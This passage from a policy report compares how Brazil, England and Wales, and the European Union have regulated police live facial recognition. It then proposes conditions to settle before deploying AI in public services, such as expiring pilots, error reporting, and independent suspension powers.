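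The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November 2026, more than nine years after the South Wales trials began. William Webster, the existing watchdog, supported the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how it would define necessity and proportionality and whether the new body would have enough resources. He had also seen differences in practice between forces. Early use in England and Wales did not prevent stronger rules, but the rules are now based on the assumption that the cameras will stay.

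### The European Union: a ban before wide use

European police had tried live facial recognition in a few places, including Berlin and Nice, but had not installed it widely when the EU legislated. A data protection law specific to police, of a kind Brazil never passed, already allowed them to identify people by biometrics only where this was strictly necessary and national law authorised it.

In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance. That December the EU's institutions agreed to a ban with exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. This supports the rival explanation of Brazil's rules, since pressure for exceptions also succeeded in Europe, which had no large installed system to protect.

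The exceptions are much narrower than Brazil's, though. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a country must first pass a law specifying which exceptions it adopts, for which crimes, and who approves each use. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Outside terrorist threats, they may use it only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, whereas in São Paulo a single operator can send a patrol.

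The biggest difference between Brazil and the EU is that when a bill stalls, police in Brazil can keep using facial recognition, while police in EU countries cannot start. EU countries can also extend the EU's ban at any time, including to private users, as EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* explains.

Italy is a test of how much people are protected when rules come before deployment, as they did in Europe. In 2021 its data protection authority found that a planned police system for live facial recognition had no legal basis. On 30 July 2026 the lower house halted a vote on a new law on facial recognition and video surveillance after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). By 1 October the country had begun live use, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026), which also reported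 that the EU's rights agency was monitoring privacy concerns. Setting rules first forced a public debate before the launch, but it did not rule out the technology.

| | Brazil | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early police use | From 2018 and 2019, soon routine | Trials from 2017 | Limited trials before the AI Act |
| First lasting legal limit on live use | No specific national statute | Court of Appeal judgment, 2020 | Police data law, then a ban from February 2025 |
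| If legislators do nothing | Police carry on | Police carry on under their own policies | Police may not start |
| Position in late 2026 | Two bills pending in Congress | Government promises a law, no bill yet in Parliament | Ban with exceptions; Italy has begun live use |

Comparing Brazil with the EU cannot isolate the effect of timing. Brazil's murder rate is many times the EU's, which would push its legislators towards permissive rules whether deployment or regulation came first. European courts and data protection authorities were also stronger to begin with. England and Wales are a closer comparison, because police there also started without a statute. Their experience suggests that an early court judgment on a small trial can improve the rules, even if it does not stop the technology from spreading.

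### What to settle before switching a system on

Brazil's experience applies to other uses of AI in public services, such as software that flags benefit fraud or checks pupils' attendance. Five conditions would have been easy to set at the start and are harder to add later.

A pilot should expire unless someone makes a case for renewing it. The 2022 plan for cameras in the Jacarezinho favela set no length for the trials. But an end date alone is not enough. The donation behind São Paulo's earlier camera platform ended in 2021, and the city cited the deadline as a reason to buy a much larger system quickly. Renewal should depend on results that officials name in advance, such as a maximum share of wrongful stops.

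Agencies should report errors from the first day. Bahia could count both alerts and warrants served at a 2019 festival, so this was feasible in the first year. A benefits office could similarly publish how many claims its software flagged, how many of those claims staff cleared, and how many decisions were overturned on appeal.

Contracts should let a city change suppliers or drop a single function. São Paulo can take its saved evidence to a new supplier, but the published figures don't include a separate price for face matching. A separate price and a right to test the software would let a city reject one function and keep the rest. São Paulo could add both when its current contract ends, in about 2028.

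Officials should correct a database before connecting AI to it, because the software will repeat errors in the records faster than a clerk would. In São Paulo, outdated warrants led to more than twice as many wrongful detentions as face mismatches, so correcting the records could have prevented more of them than perfect face-matching software.

An independent authority needs the power to suspend a system. The ANPD could not threaten Paraná with a fine when the state failed to send it documents on facial recognition in schools, and the National Human Rights Council could only ask others to suspend Smart Sampa. Even Britain's planned watchdog would have to seek a court injunction, and only in extreme cases. A better rule would let the authority suspend a system for a fixed period, with a quick appeal to a judge. A government that withheld information would then lose the use of the system until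 it answered.

### The case for deploying first

Supporters of early deployment can use Collingridge's argument to defend it. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, rules written before anyone uses it will be poor, as with São Paulo's 2022 state bill, which described the software in outdated terms. Supporters can also argue that waiting would have harmed people, since Smart Sampa's thousandth capture was a man with a 32-year sentence for rape, and Congress has still not passed the law it promised in 2018.

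Police could have learned which rules were missing without deploying thousands of cameras. In South Wales, 50 deployments with short watchlists were enough for judges to identify the gaps. São Paulo recorded 53 people taken in on outdated warrants in its first six months, and a much smaller trial would have revealed the same problem. Requiring legislation before any trial would carry a serious risk, however, because Congress could block a useful technology simply by neglecting it.

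Early deployment also provides no lessons if nobody acts on the results. Bahia later extended its system to dozens of municipalities, although nobody has published an explanation of why so few alerts at the 2019 festival in Feira de Santana led to warrants.

São Paulo could have started with a watchlist limited to people wanted for homicide, rape and robbery resulting in death. That list would have covered 86 of the 1,198 people arrested between May and November 2025, and none of the 44 people guards took in over child support warrants that were no longer valid. The city would have given up more than 1,100 arrests, about half of them probably of debtors. It could then have added other offences one at a time, as its error figures came in.
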